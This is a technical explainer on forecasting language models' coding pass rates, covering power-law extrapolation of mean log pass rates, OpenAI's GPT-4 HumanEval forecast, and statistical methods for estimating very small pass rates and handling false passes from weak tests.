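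| 1 (target) | 1.06 | 35% |
| 100 | 0.53 | 59% |

Simpler extrapolations do badly here. The measured pass rate rose by about 2.4 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, and at that pace it would reach only 12% at the target. If it instead kept growing 20-fold with every hundredfold increase in compute, it would reach about 450%.

The forecast is fairly sensitive to the measurements. If the larger model's true pass rate is 4%, the prediction becomes 28%, and if it is 6%, the prediction becomes 40%. An error in the smaller model's rate matters less. Changing that rate from 0.25% to 0.15% gives a prediction of 39%, and changing it to 0.35% gives 32%.

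The power law −ln Q = A·C^(−b) also implies that the pass rate, Q, would approach 100% with enough compute, C. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues add a constant, E, so that −ln Q = E + A·C^(−b) and the pass rate levels off at exp(−E). Krajewski and colleagues omit the constant from their main formula because a perfect score is possible in principle, but they offer a version with a lower ceiling for benchmarks that contain mislabelled or ambiguous questions. If 30% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible to pass, Q can't exceed 70%, which makes E about 0.36.

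In the worked example, a ceiling of 82% (E = 0.2) fits the two measured points equally well. It lowers the prediction for the planned model only from 35% to 32%, but for a model with 10,000 times the planned model's compute, it lowers the prediction from 77% to 66%. Results from weak models provide very little information about where the ceiling is.

A more serious risk is that the line bends. Hu and colleagues prove that if a task consists of several steps that improve at different rates, −ln p falls more and more slowly on a log-log plot, because the fast-improving steps drive progress at first and the slowest step limits it later. Suppose a problem has two steps with success rates s, where −ln s = 0.1·C^(−0.3) for one and −ln s = C^(−0.1) for the other. A developer who measured the pass rate at C = 10^(−6) and C = 10^(−4) would find 0.003% and 1.7%. Extending a straight line through those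 points would predict 52% at C = 1, but the true pass rate would be 33%.

The line can also bend the other way. Hu and colleagues show that if a model can solve a problem in several ways and its success depends on the best of them, progress speeds up when a faster-improving method overtakes the others. The extrapolation is then too low, and there may be no sign of this in the small models' results.

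### The hardest problems dominate

The logarithm gives more weight to changes in small pass rates, which makes them easier to see. The slope of ln p is 1/p, so an extra 0.1 percentage points counts 500 times as much on a problem with a pass rate of 0.1% as on one with a pass rate of 50%. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends this weighting for training models because it directs more of the training towards problems they rarely solve. When the same weighting is used for measurement, a few very hard problems can determine the trend.

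Hu and colleagues give their models' pass rates on an easy and a hard HumanEval problem. From the model with 0.5 billion parameters to the one with 1.5 billion, the rate rose from 36% to 80% on the easy problem and from 0.06% to 0.8% on the hard one. In a benchmark of just these two problems, the hard one would account for less than 2% of the increase in Q but about three quarters of the increase in the mean log pass rate. The smaller model's rate on the hard problem, 0.0625% before rounding, is what one success in 1,600 programs would give, so most of the increase in the mean log pass rate could depend on a single lucky sample.

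The three smallest models never solved the hard problem. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so one unsolved problem makes the mean log pass rate infinite however well the model does on the others. An observed zero may only mean that the researchers drew too few samples, but anyone fitting the data still has to drop the problem or replace the zero with an estimate. In contrast, −ln Q stays finite as long as the model solves at least one problem.

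### Little resolution near the top

When the pass rate is already high, its logarithm changes little as the model improves. Raising the pass rate from 90% to 99% removes nine tenths of the model's failures, which matters a great deal to users. But it multiplies the pass rate by only 1.1, so ln p increases by the same amount as when the pass rate rises from 0.1% to 0.11%.

A formula in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* shows why:

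−ln p = (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …

The negative log pass rate can be written as the sum −ln p = (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …, where (1 − p)^k is the probability that k attempts in a row all fail. On a hard problem, long runs of failures are common, so many terms contribute. At p = 0.01, the first term is 0.99 out of a total of 4.61. At p = 0.9, it is 0.1 out of 0.105, so −ln p is almost the same as the plain failure rate, 1 − p, and the logarithm barely magnifies progress.

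A log-log plot of a single problem partly makes up for this, because its vertical axis is the logarithm of −ln p. The rise from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts −ln p tenfold, which is easy to see on such an axis. The plot doesn't help with the mean log pass rate, because −ln p is averaged across problems before the second logarithm is taken. If one problem goes from 0.90 to 0.99 while another stays at 0.01, the average of −ln p falls by only 2%.

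### Log failure rate and log-odds

For nearly solved problems, one can take the logarithm of the failure rate instead. A tenfold cut in failures raises −ln(1 − p) by the same amount whatever the starting rate, but the measure changes very little with progress on hard problems. Log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), are the sum of the two measures, ln p and −ln(1 − p).

| Pass rate | −ln p | −ln(1 − p) | Log-odds |
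|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.001 | −6.91 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.01 | −4.60 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.11 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 4.60 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 6.91 | 6.91 |

Log-odds stretch both ends of the scale equally, so they suit comparisons that range from rare success to near-perfection. But they are infinite both for problems a model always solves and for problems it never solves. The log-odds of a long task are also not the sum of the log-odds of its steps, so log-odds lack the link to log-perplexity that log pass rates have.

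Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, compare several such transformations as training goals. The arcsine of the square root of p magnifies differences near 0 and 1 more gently and stays finite at both. They point out that the choice of transformation doesn't affect which model is best on a single problem, because all of these measures rise with p. Over several problems, the choice determines how much a gain on one counts against a loss on another. They see no reason to prefer any of the transformations to the plain pass rate.

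The choice matters for extrapolation even on a single problem. In the worked example, the log-odds are −5.99 at C = 10^(−5) and −2.94 at C = 10^(−3). A straight line through these points reaches 1.62 at C = 1, a pass rate of 84%, while the power law through the same points gives 35%. At C = 10^(−4), between the measured points, the predictions differ only slightly, at 1.1% for log-odds and 1.4% for the power law. A developer would need thousands of samples from a third model there to tell which is closer.

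Researchers who use the log-odds scale often avoid such a steep forecast by predicting loss, another name for log-perplexity, from compute and then predicting the pass rate from loss. Roberts and colleagues first predict a model's loss from its size and training data, then treat the average pass rate as an S-shaped function of that loss, with an adjustable ceiling. The predicted loss levels off as models grow, so the predicted pass rate does too. Krajewski and colleagues tested such two-stage methods and found that they often fitted the smaller models well but predicted the larger ones less accurately than a direct fit to compute, because errors in the predicted loss carried over into the predicted score.

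## How OpenAI predicted part of GPT-4's HumanEval performance

To forecast GPT-4's coding ability, OpenAI fitted the mean log pass rate directly to training compute. It described the forecast and the result together in March 2023, in the technical report it released with the model.

Developers normally tune a model's training settings by trial and error, but a training run the size of GPT-4's is too expensive to repeat. OpenAI therefore built training software designed to behave predictably at any scale, and tested it by predicting GPT-4's results from much smaller models. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-4*, this was the company's first large model whose training performance it could accurately predict. OpenAI also thought that rough forecasts of a model's abilities, made before training, could improve decisions about safety and deployment.

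### The fitted relation

For a set of HumanEval problems, OpenAI found that the pass rates of its models approximately followed

−(mean of ln p) = A·C^(−b),

where C is training compute. (OpenAI writes α for A and k for b.) It trained the smaller models in a similar way to GPT-4, and none of them used more than 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute.

OpenAI registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training, using only information it had before training began. This matters because a forecaster who already knows the result can adjust the method to match it, such as by leaving out a small model that doesn't fit the trend or by regrouping the problems. But OpenAI doesn't say where it registered the predictions, so outsiders can't verify the timing.

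### The 15 hardest problems and the six buckets

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest of HumanEval's 164 problems (about 9%). It sorted the other 149 into six difficulty buckets based on how well the smaller models did, and made a prediction for each bucket.

The technical report plots only one of the six difficulty buckets, the third easiest. GPT-4's result was very close to the prediction. The plot's title gives the number of problems as 23, slightly less than a sixth of 149, and OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. The horizontal axis starts at a millionth of GPT-4's compute, so the smaller models' compute varied by a factor of about a thousand at most, and OpenAI extended the line by another factor of a thousand to reach GPT-4.

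The plot's vertical axis stops at 5, which with natural logarithms is a geometric mean pass rate of about 0.7%. Even the weakest models on the plot therefore solved a typical problem in this bucket at least once in about 150 attempts. That rate is far above the 1 in 100,000 at which Hu and colleagues later began measuring small models.

OpenAI says the predictions for the other five buckets were almost as accurate, the main exception being that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. It gives no figures for any of the five and doesn't explain the shortfall.

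One possible cause is that performance on a single problem sometimes gets worse as models grow, which OpenAI mentions as a separate caveat. The formula can't represent this, because A and b are both positive, so the predicted pass rate can only rise. Averaging over a bucket usually hides these declines, but not when pass rates on the other problems are close to 100%. Suppose OpenAI had predicted a pass rate of 98% on each of 25 easy problems, and GPT-4 achieved this on 24 of them but only 30% on the last. The average pass rate would be 95% instead of 98%, but the average of −ln p would be 0.068, more than three times the predicted 0.020.

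Another possibility is a ceiling on pass rates, which OpenAI's formula doesn't include. Failures caused by faulty tests or ambiguous descriptions would show up first on the easiest problems, where a strong model rarely fails for other reasons.

### Problems that every model could solve

A single pass rate of 0 makes the mean log pass rate infinite, so OpenAI chose problems and models such that every model solved every problem at least once in some large number of samples.

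This rule excludes the problems that matter most in the argument about emergent abilities. A problem that GPT-4 solved easily and none of the small models could solve would be a good candidate for a sudden jump, but the sample can't include one. OpenAI hypothesised that the power law holds for every problem in HumanEval, but its evidence comes only from problems on which the weakest models in the fit had some success.

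The rule can also distort the pass rates of the problems that remain. Suppose a developer draws 1,000 programs per problem, and the smallest model has a true pass rate of 1 in 2,000 on each of a group of hard problems. The model will solve about 39% of them at least once, and the rest will drop out. Each surviving problem has a measured pass rate of at least 1 in 1,000, twice the true rate. The geometric mean of the measured rates is about 0.12%, compared with a true rate of 0.05%.

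Such errors make the smallest models look better than they are, which flattens the fitted line and lowers the forecast. If this model is at C = 10^(−5) and a larger one at C = 10^(−3) has a pass rate of 2.2%, the true rates give a forecast of 26% for the planned model at C = 1. The inflated rate for the smallest model lowers that forecast to 20%.

More sampling reduces this bias. With 100,000 programs per problem, the same model would almost certainly solve all of the problems, so none would drop out. A developer can also leave out the weakest models instead of the hardest problems, but then has to extrapolate from a narrower range of models. OpenAI doesn't say how it balanced the two, or whether it used the same models for all six buckets.

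### The prediction of loss on OpenAI's code

OpenAI separately predicted GPT-4's log-perplexity, or loss, on its own codebase, using the formula A·C^(−b) + E with separate values of A and b. The constant E is the loss that would remain however much compute OpenAI used, because nobody can be certain what a programmer will type next.

To forecast GPT-4's loss, OpenAI used smaller models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run started, without using any partial results from the run, and the prediction was again very accurate. This forecast was probably easier than the one for HumanEval, even though it extrapolated ten times further. OpenAI points out that loss is less noisy than most other measures, and the plot's axis goes down to a ten-billionth of GPT-4's compute, so the series of small models could be much longer.

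The codebase was also a convenient test because it was large and not in the training data, and OpenAI kept using it for this purpose. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes staff who worked on that later model calling the internal codebase their best held-out test. They explain that if test data is too similar to the training data, a change that only helps the model memorise will appear to make it more intelligent.

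Predicting this loss is different from predicting the mean log pass rate, although both are averages of negative logarithms. A model that gets better at predicting how OpenAI's programmers name variables and word comments will have a lower loss, even if it can't solve any more problems.

In its launch announcement, OpenAI treated the two forecasts as successive steps. It said it could now predict loss, the quantity that training directly minimises, and was only "starting to develop methodology" for predicting measures that are easier to interpret.

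### The headline score of 67.0%

GPT-4's published HumanEval score was 67.0%, compared with 48.1% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI obtained GPT-4's score from the base model, before training it with human feedback to follow instructions, and put no solved examples in the prompt. The score is a benchmark pass rate, Q, for all of HumanEval, including the 15 problems that OpenAI left out of its forecasts, and is not the number that OpenAI says it predicted.

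Even for a single bucket, the average score also depends on how the pass rates are spread across problems. When the average of −ln p over 23 problems is 0.5, the average score is 61% if every problem has the same pass rate, but 83% if 20 problems have a pass rate of 95% and the other three have about 3%.

The headline score implies that GPT-4's average pass rate on the 149 problems in the six buckets was between about 64%, if it always solved the 15 excluded problems, and about 74%, if it always failed them. This assumes that OpenAI used the same settings for the headline score as for the forecasts.

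The score also depends heavily on the version of the model and how it is tested. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced *HumanEval+*, which adds more tests to HumanEval, and reported that GPT-4 scored 88.4% on the original tests and 76.2% with the extra ones. A forecast of "GPT-4's HumanEval score" would therefore need to specify the version, the prompt and the tests.

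OpenAI searched GPT-4's training data for short stretches of text from each HumanEval problem and found matches for 25% of the problems. GPT-4 scored 65.58% on the rest, which implies about 71% on the ones that matched. The difference is small, and a match doesn't prove that GPT-4 had seen a solution, because OpenAI didn't include the answers in its search.

A quarter of HumanEval is about 41 problems, so at least 26 of them must have been in the six buckets. If larger models memorise more of their training data, some of the improvement on these problems could come from memory. The forecast would then be less informative about programming ability, though it could still be accurate, because the small models' results could include the same effect. OpenAI doesn't give separate trends for the problems that matched and those that didn't.

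### What OpenAI left out

Nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation, because the technical report omits most of what it would require:

- the number of programs OpenAI sampled per problem, and the temperature
- the fitted values of A and b
- the list of the 15 excluded problems and the problems in each bucket
- the pass rates on individual problems
- the plots for the other five buckets, and any margin of error for the predictions

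OpenAI also withheld GPT-4's size, training compute and training data, citing competition and safety. The plots show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. GPT-4's compute is 1 on that scale, so A equals the forecast for GPT-4, and publishing A would have revealed that forecast exactly.

Without the sample count, it is hard to know how much compute the method needs. For a model with a pass rate of 0.7% on each of 23 problems, a developer would need about 900 programs per problem for a 95% chance of solving every problem at least once. The harder buckets would have needed more. Hu and colleagues later attempted an open reproduction with their own small models, using a sampling method called PassUntil.

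### Hindsight Neglect

OpenAI warned that some abilities were still hard to predict, and gave the Hindsight Neglect task as an example. The task was one of the winners of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition to find tasks on which language models get worse as they get larger.

In Hindsight Neglect, the model reads about a bet and has to decide from the odds, not the outcome, whether the person was right to take it. For example, a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $20 is a bad one even if the person wins. In all of the prompt's solved examples, the good bets win and the bad bets lose. The final question breaks this pattern, so a model that learns from the examples to judge by the result will get it wrong.

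OpenAI plotted the accuracy of three older models (ada, babbage and curie), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Accuracy fell with scale until GPT-4, which reversed the trend. Anyone extrapolating from the earlier models would have predicted that GPT-4 would do even worse. OpenAI noted that Jason Wei and colleagues had recently found similar reversals on other tasks.

This forecast failed because the trend changed direction, not because pass rates were poorly measured. The earlier models' answers were easy to score and showed a clear trend, so more samples would only have increased confidence in the wrong forecast. The success on HumanEval is therefore evidence only for short Python functions that the smaller models could already sometimes write, and the method needs separate testing on other tasks.

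### Later predictions

In 2023, OpenAI said that it planned to refine its methods and register predictions for various abilities before it began training large models, and that it hoped other developers would do the same. This would have been a stricter standard than for GPT-4, when it registered the HumanEval predictions before training ended.

OpenAI does not appear to have published any further predictions of this kind, though it has continued to describe forecasting as part of its work. In an update for the Paris AI summit in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) listed "forecasting" advanced abilities among the tasks of its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks. When the company released GPT-4.5 that month, Mark Chen, one of its research leaders, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that the model was the next point on a predictable trend. But a statement at release is much weaker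 evidence than a number registered before training, because nobody can check what the company would have said if the results had been different.

Published forecasts would also help people outside AI companies. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) argues that companies should state before training how capable they expect a model to be. Governments would then have more time to prepare for the model's effects and could compare the forecast with the finished model.

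By November 2026, OpenAI was publishing the log-perplexity of its models from GPT-3.5 onwards. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that it had not been clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level.

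## Estimating very small pass rates

OpenAI never said how many programs it sampled to measure the weak models it used for its GPT-4 forecast. The number matters because, at small pass rates, the logarithm magnifies errors as much as progress.

### How many samples a rare success needs

Suppose a model writes n programs for one problem and c of them pass. The obvious estimate of the pass rate is p̂ = c/n, which has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. A small change in p changes ln p by 1/p times as much, so the variance of the logarithm is approximately

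Var(ln p̂) ≈ (1/p²) · p(1 − p)/n = (1 − p)/(np).

The square root of (1 − p)/(np) is the standard error of ln p̂, which is roughly the relative error in p̂. A 10% error at p = 0.001 requires (1 − p)/(np) = 0.01, so n = 99,900 samples.

When p is small, the formula is close to 1/(np), or one divided by the expected number of passes. Reducing the error to 10% therefore takes about 100 passes, however rare they are, and reducing it to 30% takes about 11.

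| Pass rate | Samples for a 10% error | Samples for a 30% error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 900 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 9,900 | 1,100 |
| 0.001 | 99,900 | 11,100 |
| 0.0001 | 999,900 | 111,100 |

If all 164 HumanEval problems had a pass rate of 0.001, measuring each rate to within 10% would take 16 million programs, about 500 times as many as a standard evaluation uses with 200 samples per problem.

A forecast of the mean log pass rate needs fewer samples per problem, because errors on different problems partly cancel. If the error on each problem is 30%, the error in the geometric mean of all 164 is about 2%. Giving hard problems a larger share of the samples also helps. The formula implies that the best number of samples for each problem is proportional to √((1 − p)/p), so a problem with a pass rate of 0.001 should get about 32 times as many samples as one with a pass rate of 0.5.

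Errors in small pass rates also have fairly little effect on the power-law fit. A developer fits a straight line to ln(−ln p), and on that scale an error in ln p is divided by −ln p. At p = 0.001, a 10% error in p̂ changes −ln p by only 1.4%. At p = 0.9, −ln p is just 0.105, and estimating it to within 1.4% would take about 48,000 samples.

### Problems with no passes

These formulas only work if the model passes at least a few times. If it never passes, the estimated log pass rate is minus infinity. The chance of this is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np), which is 37% with 1,000 samples and a pass rate of 1 in 1,000.

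*Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling* (van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma, 2020) describes the same problem in computer models of human behaviour. It compares the problem to losing 100 times in a row on a slot machine. The win rate is probably low, but the player can't tell whether it is 0.1%, 0.01% or zero. The difference matters little to a gambler deciding whether to continue, but it is enormous on a logarithmic scale.

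With a fixed number of samples, any rule that assigns a finite estimate of ln p to each possible number of passes is biased for some values of p. This is because the rule's average estimate stays bounded as p approaches 0, while ln p falls without limit.

The simplest remedy is to drop problems with no passes, but this keeps lucky results while discarding unlucky ones. Another is to add imaginary results, called pseudo-counts. Van Opheusden and colleagues use (c + 1)/(n + 1) as a fixed-sample estimate to compare with their own method. A third option, the Bayesian approach, starts with a prior belief about p and updates it with the results. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) uses a uniform prior, which treats every pass rate as equally likely at first. With only two outcomes, the estimate becomes (c + 1)/(n + 2), which is almost the same as adding one pass, but the method also gives a measure of uncertainty.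 Another common prior, the Jeffreys prior, adds half a pass and half a failure.

The table gives the typical estimate (the geometric mean over many repetitions) from 1,000 samples.

| True pass rate | Drop zeros | Add one pass | Add half a pass and half a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95% | 1.05% | 1.00% |
| 0.1% | 0.14% | 0.18% | 0.12% |
| 0.01% | 0.10% | 0.11% | 0.06% |

All three remedies work well when the expected number of passes is ten and badly when it is 0.1. If a model's true pass rate rises tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%, its estimated pass rate rises by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.1. Like OpenAI's exclusion of unsolved problems, this underestimate of the improvement can make the forecast for a larger model too low.

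Even very large samples can leave many problems with no passes. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) analyses public data in which Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct attempted each of 140 competitive programming problems 10,000 times and never solved 87 of them. Using a pseudo-count of one pass instead of half a pass would double the estimate for each of those 87 problems and raise the geometric mean for the whole set by more than 50%, so the mean log pass rate of such a benchmark can depend heavily on the pseudo-count.

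### Sampling until a program passes

The alternative is to decide in advance how many passes to collect instead of how many programs to sample. In inverse binomial sampling, the method that van Opheusden and colleagues recommend, the evaluator stops at the first pass. If this is the K-th sample, the estimate of ln p is

−(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(K − 1)),

or 0 if the first sample passes. For example, if the first pass is the fifth sample, the estimate is −2.08, which corresponds to a pass rate of 12.5%.

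This estimate is exactly right on average. The sum includes the term 1/k only if the first k samples all fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)^k. The average of the sum is therefore (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …, which is the series for −ln p.

The method takes 1/p samples on average, so it draws more samples for harder problems. A single estimate is noisy, but its variance never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however small p is. One such estimate for each of HumanEval's 164 problems would therefore give the mean log pass rate a standard error of at most 0.10. If every problem had a pass rate of 0.001, this would take about 164,000 programs, compared with 16 million to estimate each pass rate to within 10%.

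Van Opheusden and colleagues point out that when estimates for many items are added up, the random error grows with the square root of the number of items, while the bias grows in direct proportion to it. An unbiased method with noisy individual estimates can therefore give a more accurate benchmark average than a less noisy method with a small bias.

The main drawback is that the evaluator can't know how long the search will last. The search will never end if the model can't solve the problem, so in practice the evaluator has to set a limit. Problems that reach the limit, like those with zero passes in a fixed sample, have to be dropped or given an assumed value.

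### PassUntil and the 0.05% prediction

Hu and colleagues built PassUntil on the same idea. The evaluator tests each program as soon as the model writes it and stops once r programs have passed. If this takes K samples, the estimated pass rate is r/K. They suggest an r of 1 or 2 to save compute, with a limit of 100,000 samples on most tasks and 10,000 on HumanEval.

If sampling stops at the r-th success, after K attempts, r/K is the maximum likelihood estimate of the pass rate, meaning the rate under which the observed result is most probable. But it is biased upward, because an occasional early success produces a very high estimate. With r = 1 and a true pass rate of 0.1%, the average of 1/K is about 0.69%. The bias is smaller on a logarithmic scale. For any small pass rate, the geometric mean of the estimates is about 78% too high with r = 1 and 31% too high with r = 2. For r = 1, the sum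 used in inverse binomial sampling removes the logarithmic bias without requiring more attempts.

It isn't clear how much this affects the published HumanEval results. The paper lists pass rates on two problems for six models, all multiples of 1/1,600. One is 79.7%, which can't equal 1/K or 2/K for any whole number K. These figures probably came from a fixed 1,600 samples per problem, which would avoid the stopping rule's bias but could again produce estimates of zero.

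To test whether pass rates are predictable, Hu and colleagues trained two series of seven models each, ranging from 0.03 billion to 2.4 billion parameters. They trained the first series only on code and the second on a mixture of code and other text, using about 20 tokens per parameter for each model. They then used the six smaller models in each series to predict the pass rate of the largest.

They made each prediction in two ways. The dataset-level fit averages the pass rates over all problems and fits one curve to the average. The instance-level fit uses a separate curve for each problem and averages the predictions. Many hard problems had too few passes to fit a curve, so for these the researchers also used the probability the model assigned to a reference solution.

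| Task (model series) | Actual pass rate | Dataset-level prediction | Instance-level prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (1) | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval (2) | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding (2) | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie (2) | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's headline result is the prediction of 5.987% in the first row, which differs from the actual pass rate by 0.05%, or 0.003 percentage points. It is the most accurate of eight predictions, and the other seven were off by 2% to 21%. On Emoji Movie, where the model has to name a film described in emojis, the instance-level method did worse than the simpler one.

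The evaluation also couldn't reliably measure a gap as small as 0.003 points. Even with 10,000 samples for every HumanEval problem, random error in the measured pass rate would probably be between 0.01 and 0.02 points. Repeating the evaluation could easily have produced a gap several times as large, so the closeness of the match was partly luck.

The extrapolation was also short. The largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and used about 2.5 times as much training compute, whereas OpenAI's HumanEval forecast covered a gap of at least 1,000 times in compute. Hu and colleagues show that pass rates well below 1% can follow a regular trend, but their experiment gives little evidence on whether such a trend continues across the gaps that matter for a frontier model.

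### Accelerated emergence

Some tasks didn't follow the power law. Hu and colleagues tested eight artificial tasks from BIG-Bench in which the model has to work out an unfamiliar rule from four examples. One task is to rewrite a date such as 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five of the eight tasks, performance improved faster and faster as the models grew, even on a log-log scale, where a power law is a straight line. Hu and colleagues call this accelerated emergence. On the other three tasks, one or both of the two smallest models failed all 100,000 attempts, which left too few points to judge the shape of the curve.

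This result is a warning for forecasters, because finer measurement made the early progress visible without making it follow the expected formula.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a faster-improving method overtakes the others, and that each method is a separate circuit, or internal mechanism, in the model. A formula that assumes two circuits fitted the results better than the ordinary power law. But it has more adjustable parameters, and they fitted it to existing results instead of using it to predict a new model's results. They call their validation of the hypothesis superficial.

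Averaging could also explain the bend. For these tasks, the researchers averaged the pass rate over 20 questions before taking logarithms, which can produce the same curve if some questions are much harder than others. They assumed the questions within a task were about equally hard because all of them test one skill. A separate curve for each question would show whether this assumption was right.

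### Wrong programs that pass

A pass rate measures how often programs pass the tests, which is not quite the same as how often they are correct. If a fraction t of a model's programs are correct and a fraction f of the wrong ones pass anyway, the recorded pass rate is

p = t + (1 − t)·f.

A small false-pass rate has little effect when many of the programs are correct, but when correct programs are rare, false passes can outnumber them. For example, if 1 in 2,000 wrong programs passes the tests, this happens once fewer than about 1 in 2,000 programs are correct.

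| Correct programs | Recorded pass rate | Share of passes that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.051% | 98% |
| 0.01% | 0.060% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 33% |
| 1% | 1.05% | 5% |

From the first row to the last, the model becomes 1,000 times more likely to write a correct program, but its recorded pass rate rises only about 20-fold. This also distorts forecasts. If the models in the second and fourth rows used 10^(−5) and 10^(−3) of a planned model's compute, extrapolating from their true rates would predict that about 20% of the planned model's programs will be correct, while extrapolating from their recorded rates would predict a pass rate of only 11%. Taking more samples doesn't help, because it gives a more precise estimate of how often programs pass, not how often they are correct.

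Stopping at the first pass is especially risky, since a single false pass ends the search. Hu and colleagues had a similar problem with Emoji Movie, which counts an answer as correct if it contains the film's title. Some titles are common words, such as "it", so a model could produce them by accident. Large and small models did about equally well on these questions, and the researchers removed 9 of the 50.

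HumanEval's tests are too weak to catch many wrong programs. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* gives the example of a function that should return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. ChatGPT's version sorted the elements and then converted them to a Python set, which doesn't preserve order. It passed every original test because its outputs happened to be in the right order.

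To build HumanEval+, the researchers asked ChatGPT for about 30 difficult inputs per problem and automatically altered these to produce about 1,000 more. They ran each model's program and a reference solution on the same inputs and compared the outputs. The average number of tests per problem rose from 9.6 to 764.1. They also found mistakes in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions, including a date checker with a missing bracket that rejected 31 December 1999, so they rewrote and retested all the solutions.

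Scores fell for almost all of the 26 models tested, by up to 19.3% for pass@1 and 28.9% for pass@100. Some rankings changed too. ChatGPT had matched or beaten two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, on the original tests, but with the extra tests it scored 63.4%, below their 64.6% and 67.1%.

The results for StableLM, one of the weakest models, show why average scores can hide the problem. Its pass@1 only fell from 2.7% to 2.6%, because most of its passes came from easy problems. But its pass@100 fell from 15.8% to 11.9%. For about a quarter of the problems it had apparently solved within 100 attempts, all of its passes were false. The mean log pass rate gives such problems the same weight as easy ones, so it is more vulnerable to weak tests than the average pass rate.

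Passes from weaker models are also more likely to be false. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) collected at least 200 HumanEval samples per problem from each of a range of models and ran the passing programs on HumanEval+, which has more tests. The less accurate the model, the larger the share of its passes that failed the extra tests. In their simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B, based on its measured results, 87% of programs are correct on easy problems and 13% on hard ones, and a quarter of wrong programs pass. About 4% of passes are therefore false on easy problems and about 63% on hard ones.

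Both patterns make the weakest models look better than they are, and a forecast depends on those models. The effect came mainly from problems with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 problems in one of Stroebl and colleagues' analyses, more than 10% of passing programs were wrong. A developer could leave such problems out of a forecast, or at least check whether the trend changes without them.

Running 764 tests on 100,000 samples per problem would take a lot of compute, but there are ways to run fewer tests. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* also presents a reduced version of HumanEval+ with only 16.1 tests per problem, which caught nearly as many mistakes. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on this version, only 1.8 percentage points more than on the full one. An evaluator can also run the extra tests only on programs that pass the original ones. If only ten of the 100,000 samples pass, someone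 can read all ten.

Adding more tests may not reveal every mistake. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that the tests in a later benchmark, LiveCodeBench, also missed errors and made models look better than they were. It warns that tests written by language models tend to target the mistakes those models make and often miss bugs in code written by people.

### Measuring rare successes with fewer samples

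One way to save samples is to estimate the pass rates of all the problems together. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) assume that the pass rates across a benchmark follow a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. They fit this curve to the numbers of passes and attempts, so problems with no passes need no special treatment. They also always sample next from the problems with the fewest passes so far.

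The method was tested on data with 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems. It used a small part of the data to predict how many problems a model would solve within up to 1,000 attempts. Its predictions were closer to the full results than those of two earlier methods, one of which sometimes predicted success rates above 100%.

The fitted curve also implies a mean log pass rate, ψ(α) − ψ(α + β), where ψ is the digamma function. But this value depends heavily on the shape of the curve near zero, where there is the least data. With α = 0.5 and β = 5, the average pass rate is 9.1% and the geometric mean is 2.8%. Halving both parameters leaves the average unchanged but lowers the geometric mean to 0.6%.

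Singh and Singh argue that the assumed curve supplies information the data don't contain. If the problems are drawn at random from a larger pool, n attempts at each are enough to estimate the chance of failing up to n times in a row, but generally not the chance of a longer run of failures, however many problems are added. The same limit applies to the mean log pass rate, because the series for −ln p includes the chances of runs of failures of every length.

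They measured the resulting uncertainty for four model-benchmark pairs. With 16 attempts per problem, the highest and lowest possible chances of failing 1,000 times in a row differed by a factor of 1.5 in the best case and more than 2,600 in the worst. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one problem had a pass rate of 0.13% and all the others were above 20%. A single beta curve can't easily represent such an outlier, and its forecast understated the remaining failures at least 85-fold when they smoothed the data with the Jeffreys prior. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses a mixture of several beta curves, which can fit more varied benchmarks, and gives confidence intervals for the results.

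Other methods make successes more common and then correct the estimate to account for this. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes importance sampling, in which the evaluator samples from a different distribution that produces the rare result more often. For code, that distribution could be the same model with a hint in its prompt. A passing program that is 1,000 times more likely with the hint than without it gets a weight of one thousandth of a pass. The method can be unreliable if a few programs have very large weights.

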